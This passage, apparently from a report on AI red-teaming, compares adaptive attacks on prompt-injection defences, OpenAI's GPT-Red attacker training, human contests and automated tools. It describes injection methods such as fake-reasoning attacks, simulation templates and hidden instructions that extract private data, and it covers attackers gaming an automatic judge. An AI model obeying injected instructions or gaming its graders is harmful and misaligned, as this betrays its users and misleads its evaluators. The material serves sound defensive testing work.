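If the new emails avoid the phrases in the old ones but all lead to the same forwarding call, retraining the filter will probably produce the same pattern again, so it makes more sense for the developer to restrict the call.

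### Why saved attacks lose value

Developers can train a model or filter on saved attacks, such as emails from strangers that contain instructions for the model. The training may teach the general rule that the model shouldn't follow instructions in a stranger's email, or only what the saved emails look like. Both give the same score on the saved attacks, so developers can't tell from that score whether the fix will stop the new attacks that attackers switch to when the old ones fail.

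One of OpenAI's own tests went through this cycle. It measured resistance to known prompt injections in connectors, which link a model to services such as email. VentureBeat reports that the score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, so the share of successful attacks rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. The test could therefore still detect a change, though VentureBeat complains that OpenAI published only the one figure, so outsiders can't judge how much of the drop was chance. In August 2026, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. A month later, OpenAI retired the test because recent models had saturated it, scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

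A perfect score on known attacks is useful because many real attackers copy existing attacks. But it does not show how well the system will resist an adaptive attack, which is developed against its current defence.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere measured that difference for 12 published defences. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, typically using fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose generators not adapted to the defence. The researchers instead attacked each defence with whichever method they thought most likely to beat it. Their methods included reinforcement learning, gradient search and a genetic search in which a language model proposed the changes. They used plenty of computing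 power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that stress or repeat the user's task, or tell the model to resist harm | 3 | Above 95% for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that detect attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 76% to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

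On AgentDojo, a public test with fixed attacks, attack success rates had been as low as 1 percent against two of the instruction-based defences. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, one of the models from the email contest, rose from 2 percent with the fixed attacks to 96 percent with the adaptive search. Against one of the hidden checks, 76 percent of attacks succeeded when the search had no information about the check, and 95 percent succeeded once the attacker knew how it worked.

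These results show that a determined attacker could beat each defence, but not how long an ordinary attacker would need. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and when attacking filters they gave the search access to the filter's confidence score, which many outsiders could not see. The tests also differ between defences, so the table cannot be used to rank them. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, although combining several filters did not stop adaptive attacks.

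All 12 defences depend on a model recognising an attack or behaving well despite it, and none sets a fixed limit on what the tools may do. The results are therefore a reason to prefer limits enforced by permissions and code when an attack needs a tool to cause harm, but they don't show how well such limits would work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* draws a lesson for retraining from older research on image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, but generating new attacks against the model during training gave some, at least against the kinds of attack included.

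### How OpenAI hardened GPT-5.6

OpenAI's work with GPT-Red, its attacker trained by self-play, is the largest published attempt at this kind of training for language models. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a GPT-5-series model against each of three attackers: a fixed prompted model, the same kind of model that could test its attacks first, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third attacker was the most resistant on tests not included in training.

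For GPT-5.6 itself, OpenAI mixed prompt injections written by GPT-Red into the model's ordinary training tasks. It kept several kinds of material out of training so that the tests would not simply measure memory:

- **Strong attacks.** OpenAI ran each attack in a set several times against a defending model and ranked the attacks by success rate. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and OpenAI tested it on the stronger half.
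- **Datasets.** In each area, such as web search or function calling, one whole dataset stayed out of training.
- **A whole domain.** The training attacks included none on agents doing software work with files and other tools.

Resistance on these held-out sets rose during training to more than 50 percent, and to 89 percent on the best set. OpenAI's other tests had very different results. The table shows all the results as attack success rates.

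| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and domain | 11% to just under 50% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in a copy of a 2025 contest | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections overall | 0.05% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest, replayed | 0%, after a person corrected one grading error |

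The highest and lowest nonzero rates differ by a factor of up to about 1,000, partly because of how the attacks were selected. The 0.05 percent that OpenAI reports is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones, while the held-out strong attacks had already worked against another model. Suppose half the attacks in a set work 1 percent of the time and the other half work 41 percent of the time. The average for the whole set is 21 percent, but a test that uses only the stronger half gives 41 percent.

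The route of the injection also matters. A direct injection comes from a user who plainly ranks below the developer, and a program can often check whether the model broke the rule. An indirect injection arrives in a page or file that the model must still use, so the model has to separate information from instructions. The held-out sets consist of indirect injections, some in a domain where GPT-5.6 had seen no such attacks. Errors and ambiguities in the tests also lower some of the scores. Wallace and colleagues say these flaws sometimes make 100 percent unattainable for any model, but do not say how much of the remaining failure the flaws explain.

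The saved human attacks from the contest were old when GPT-5.6 was tested on them, and people had written them against other models. A 0 percent success rate for these attacks is therefore compatible with a success rate of several percent for new attacks in the same scenarios.

Training on the weaker half of the attacks and testing on the stronger half is a demanding test, because the model cannot pass by memorizing particular attacks. But both halves came from GPT-Red, so they may share patterns that another attacker's attacks would lack. For its fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

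A model can also resist attacks by refusing more requests or using tools less, so the training also rewarded defenders for finishing the user's task. OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 for this problem by testing its general abilities and giving it legitimate requests that an over-cautious model might refuse. OpenAI reports that normal abilities were unaffected and concludes that the gains came from better resistance, not from refusing by default or avoiding tools. A developer who uses the model in a particular product still needs to include legitimate requests from that product in the test suite.

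### Results for the GPT-6 series

OpenAI continued this training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In OpenAI's internal tests with GPT-Red, the share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. For direct injections, the share fell to 0.01 percent, and OpenAI now considers that test saturated as well.

An outside test showed a smaller gain. Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The best-of-15 ASR was 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A best-of-15 rate of 8.5 percent implies a success rate of about 0.6 percent per attempt if all the scenarios are equally vulnerable, and a higher average if they are not. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore at least about three times as successful per attempt as those in OpenAI's internal test. This may be because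 Astra had trained against attacks like those in the internal test, but it could also be because Gray Swan picked its attacks from contests, which favours strong ones.

Resistance also varies within the series. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's October results, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections but only 97.13 percent of indirect ones. Its 2.87 percent failure rate on indirect injections is nearly 14 times Astra's. If the email assistant's developer switched from Astra to Sol, the direct tests would show no difference, but injections in strangers' emails might succeed far more often.

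## Dividing the work between human testers and automated tools

OpenAI could test GPT-5.6 with both a purpose-built attacker and attacks from a contest that drew hundreds of people. Most teams have to choose how much of each kind of testing to pay for, and the evidence seems to conflict. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than human contestants did, but in an earlier study people beat every challenge and an automated search did not.

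### GPT-Red against human contestants

The human results come from a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AI companies and government institutes. Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The 464 contestants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios specified the user's task, where the attacker could insert text, and the harmful action to cause. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

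OpenAI built its own copy of the contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 there. In their announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and human testers in 13 percent.

The 13 percent may be the average success rate of individual human attacks, since the technical paper on GPT-Red labels the same comparison "average ASR". It can't be the share of scenarios that the contestants broke between them. The organisers saved up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, and 109 of the saved attacks had worked on GPT-5.1, so contestants must have broken that model in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32 percent.

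Repeated access to the target explains part of the gap. Wallace and colleagues gave the same scenarios to GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and did clearly better when it could query the target. GPT-Red, with the same access, did best. Contestants could also query their targets, and made about four attempts for each attack they submitted for judging. But they did not know which model they were attacking and divided their time among 13 models, whereas GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's own models. Outsiders also can't check how closely OpenAI's copy of the contest matches the original, for example in how strictly it judges whether the agent's reply hides the attack.

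The result is good evidence that GPT-Red writes stronger attacks than a typical contestant when someone else has chosen the goal and the place for the attack, but it doesn't establish that GPT-Red would outperform the contestants as a group. Wallace and colleagues say that it is not universally better than human testers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study of 12 published defences, found that a crowd of people outperformed an automated search. More than 500 people took part in its contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated all 40 challenges. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, people collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69 percent of the time for the automated search.

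This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people broke it. Individual submissions usually failed. On the challenge that used the MELON defence, for instance, no more than 2.4 percent of submissions succeeded against any of the six models. The automated search also used a general-purpose model without special training to propose changes to earlier attacks, and GPT-Red came nine months later.

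A fairer test would give people and tools the same scenarios, information and number of queries, and record what each side cost. Such tests are rare. Dheekonda, who builds an automated testing agent, says in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that nobody has formally compared the agent with expert humans. Although he has some incentive to say the opposite, he thinks skilled people are still better at chaining flaws in new ways.

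### People who choose automation

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied testers who decided for themselves whether to automate. Their company, Dreadnode, runs a free practice site called Crucible, where users try to make a language model reveal a hidden string or break some other rule. Users can type into a chat window or write a program that sends the attacks. Over 400 days, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

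The researchers counted each person's work on each challenge as one case. People solved the challenge in 69.5 percent of the 347 cases that involved any automation, and in 47.6 percent of the cases where they worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. Manual solutions were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for solutions that used automation.

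The published figures make it unlikely that automation users succeeded more often because they picked easier challenges. If the manual testers had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as the automation users, their success rate would have been about 48 percent, almost exactly what it was.

Differences between the people are harder to rule out. Someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle may be more skilled than average, and is probably more determined. Sorting the sessions added to the problem, because Mulla and colleagues had no record of who used a program and had to infer it from the number, timing and content of requests. Their first rule labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who tried a few prompts and left lowered the manual success rate. The same rule made manual work look fast, because people have no reason to write a program for a challenge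 they can solve in two minutes. Two language models later judged the less obvious sessions. One counted 580 automated sessions, while the other counted 881.

The study is therefore strong evidence that persistent automated attempts solve many of these puzzles, but only weak evidence that giving a particular tester a program would raise their success rate by 22 percentage points. Comparing each person's results with and without automation would remove some of the differences in skill, and randomly assigning people to one method would be even better.

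Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated execution. People who used both manual and automated methods on a challenge solved it less often (63.1 percent) than those who only automated (76.9 percent). This is weak evidence against the recommendation, because many people probably turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would have given the mixed group more of the hard challenges.

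### Finding new kinds of failure

The usual argument for human testers is that an automated tool searches only for what someone has specified. If nobody has thought of a kind of harm, the tool has no goal or success criterion for it and may miss it thousands of times.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give examples from the Microsoft red team's work on more than 100 products. In one video-processing application, the team found an outdated component that let an attacker reach the company's internal network with a crafted video file. The flaw had nothing to do with the model's answers, so a generator that writes prompts would never have found it. In another operation, testers used prompt injections in a less common language to learn the names of internal functions. They then hid instructions in outside material to get a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data.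 They wrote all the injections by hand, and each step used what the previous one had revealed.

These cases show what people found, but Microsoft did not have an automated tool attempt the same tasks. OpenAI, which builds such tools, says in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work.

GPT-Red is the strongest evidence against this argument. According to Wallace and colleagues, an early version found a class of prompt injection that was new to them, in which the attack imitates the target's own reasoning. Nobody had told it to try this. It was rewarded for successful attacks, and the strategy emerged late in training, after simpler attacks had become less effective.

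So a tool can discover a method its makers had not thought of. But OpenAI had supplied the goal, the place for the attack and the test of success, so the discovery is not evidence that GPT-Red would find a harm missing from its list of goals, or a flaw in a video component.

People also came up with fake reasoning. Contestants used it in 13,878 attempts in the 2025 contest, and its 4.3 percent success rate was the highest of the 27 strategies that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* identifies. Wallace and colleagues also credit a separate research group with finding it at about the same time. It is unclear who found it first, but the example doesn't show that a machine was needed.

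Automated tools are also becoming less limited. Language models can propose attack goals, as in the work by Beutel and colleagues, and garak's Agent Breaker picks targets from a list of an agent's tools. A person still has to decide which of the proposed harms matter for the product. At DEF CON in 2024, the flaw in OLMo's legal advice became a finding because a participant read the model card and noticed what it left out.

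### Coverage, cost and repeatability

Tools can try many more attacks than people can. Automated sessions on Crucible averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. In one case that Mulla and colleagues describe, a program extracted a secret from a database on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In another, a person needed only 12 attempts because they thought to present the request as a guessing game.

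A large crowd doesn't guarantee wide coverage. The 50 most active people in the 2025 contest accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. One reusable template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 saved attacks that used it came from a single contestant, so counting them as 63 separate findings would greatly overstate the contest's coverage.

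Prize money understates the cost of human testing. The 2025 contest paid less than $5 per successful attack, and Gray Swan (2025) reports $171,800 in prizes for 62,000 successes in an earlier contest on AI agents, or less than $3 each. These figures leave out the organisers' staff, the computing costs and the many hours for which contestants earned nothing, so a company that hires testers by the hour will pay far more. GPT-Red, by contrast, is expensive to train but then produces attacks cheaply. OpenAI mainly complains that human testing takes too long to organise and can't supply enough varied attacks to train a model.

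Attacks that people write often work again. When the organisers of the 2025 contest reran saved attacks on the models where those attacks had first succeeded, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Text attacks from the random Best-of-N search worked again only 30 percent of the time on average. The two tests used different models and goals, so the comparison only weakly suggests that human attacks depend less on luck.

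The search is much easier to repeat with a tool than with human testers, because a person who has found one weakness can't forget it and start afresh. Two people given the same instructions will also try different things. That variety is useful for discovery, but it makes a month in which testers found nothing hard to compare with the month before.

### Judgement and realism

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that language models judge simple questions well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. They are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and in several operations Microsoft had to ask specialists how dangerous a reply was. Microsoft's testers also play users in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative or someone who talks of self-harm. They are writing guidelines for these tests with psychologists and doctors. It is difficult to write a rule for deciding whether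 a reply would make things worse for such a person.

Language and culture raise a similar problem. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. A tool can translate test prompts into many more. But a remark that is harmless in one country may be inflammatory in another, and translated tests would miss such remarks unless someone who knew the country had written a suitable goal.

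Automated attackers also exploit mistakes in scoring. One in *The Attacker Moves Second* raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. Human testers also have an incentive to exploit the rules when there are prizes. The study's human contest used an automatic judge that sometimes failed, so the organisers had people rule on appeals.

Neither a contest nor a generator closely reproduces a real attacker. Participants in the 2025 contest could read the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger emailing the assistant would have to guess both, so the organisers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that real attackers tend to use simple methods, and that handwritten jailbreaks spread on online forums far more than the character strings that gradient searches produce.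 Some failures also occur without an attacker, and Microsoft considers it probably worse when an ordinary user gets harmful content by accident than when someone works hard to obtain it.

Red-teaming contests include people who change their approach when a defence stops them. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, values contests for this reason in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, especially for testing models that already resist known attacks. Developers that have strong automated attackers still pay for contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of Gray Swan's contest up to August 2026. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public contest against agents in the software that customers use, which should be more realistic than a simulated scenario.

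### A working division of labour

People should explore the system and choose the goals, tools should vary and repeat the attacks, and people should then check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts. Suppose a tester notices that an email assistant keeps notes about its user, and wonders whether a stranger's email could plant a false one. The tester writes down what would count as success and tries a dozen emails until one works. An attack generator then produces variants, and the harness replays them. The tester reads some of the results, including some that the judge marked as failures.

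Microsoft divided the work in much this way when it tested an image generator for gender bias. People wrote prompts that mentioned a secretary and a boss without specifying their sex. The team then generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand. That many images are enough to reveal a strong tendency that a single image could not show.

Tools can also help sort what people find. The organisers of the 2025 contest had language models tag the strategies in the submissions and group more than 150,000 descriptions. The researchers then reviewed the shortened list by hand and settled on the final 27.

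Ahmad and colleagues consider outside human testers particularly useful when a model gains a new ability and nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure. The testers' findings can then inform an automated evaluation, which frees them to test other areas.

Another reason to keep people involved is to maintain their skills. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares this work with content moderation and argues that automation should protect testers' expertise and well-being. Automation can spare testers from reading thousands of disturbing replies. But if they only approve automated verdicts, the team may end up with nobody who can recognize a wrong one.

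### An example with 40 hours and 6,000 runs

Suppose one tester has a working week to test the email assistant, and the team can afford 6,000 runs of it. The figures are invented, but they give an idea of the proportions.

| Work | Done by | Hours | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose ten attack goals and write success criteria | Person | 6 | 0 |
| Explore by hand, at 15 attempts an hour | Person | 12 | 180 |
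| Set up the generator and harness | Person | 5 | 0 |
| Search, with 200 attempts per goal | Tool | 0 | 2,000 |
| Send the plain, undisguised request 200 times per goal as a control | Tool | 0 | 2,000 |
| Replay 50 apparent successes ten times each | Tool | 0 | 500 |
| Run the 12 best attacks 40 more times each | Tool | 0 | 480 |
| Run 20 variants of each of four distinct attacks, ten times each | Tool | 0 | 800 |
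| Check 100 judged successes and 100 judged failures, at two minutes each | Person | 7 | 0 |
| Group the findings and look for causes | Person | 6 | 0 |
| Write the report | Person | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | 5,960 |

If the tester divided the manual attempts equally, each goal would get 18. An attack that works 1 percent of the time would then have a 17 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 87 percent over the 200 automated attempts. The 12 hours of exploration are worthwhile because they may reveal an eleventh goal. If that happens early in the week, the tester should give the new goal the runs meant for the least promising of the original ten.

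The balance also depends on prices. If a tester costs $100 an hour and a run costs 5 cents, including the calls to the attacker and judge, then 40 hours of the tester's time cost $4,000 and about 6,000 runs cost $300, so there would be little reason to save on runs. An agent that works for a long time on each task might cost $1 per run. The same runs would then cost about $6,000, more than the tester, so the tester should spend longer choosing goals and drop the weak ones before the search.

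Many near-duplicate findings are a sign that testers are automating too many attacks from too few ideas. If 200 successful attack emails all rely on the same fake message from an administrator, the engineer has one problem to fix, and another 2,000 runs will probably produce more of the same. The tester should stop the search and try new goals or other ways into the system, such as calendar invitations.

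Striking findings that no one can rerun point to the opposite problem. The tester is exploring productively but isn't saving complete traces or leaving enough runs for replays. It would help to move a few hundred runs from the search to replays and to send all manual attempts through the harness so that it records them. A tester who spends an afternoon rewording one email is also doing too much by hand, since a generator could do that work overnight.

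Checking the verdicts can reveal a third problem, which is that the generator has been learning to exploit the judge's errors. If the tester overturns 30 of the 100 attacks that the judge marked as successful, this has probably happened, and the team should correct the judge before running another search.
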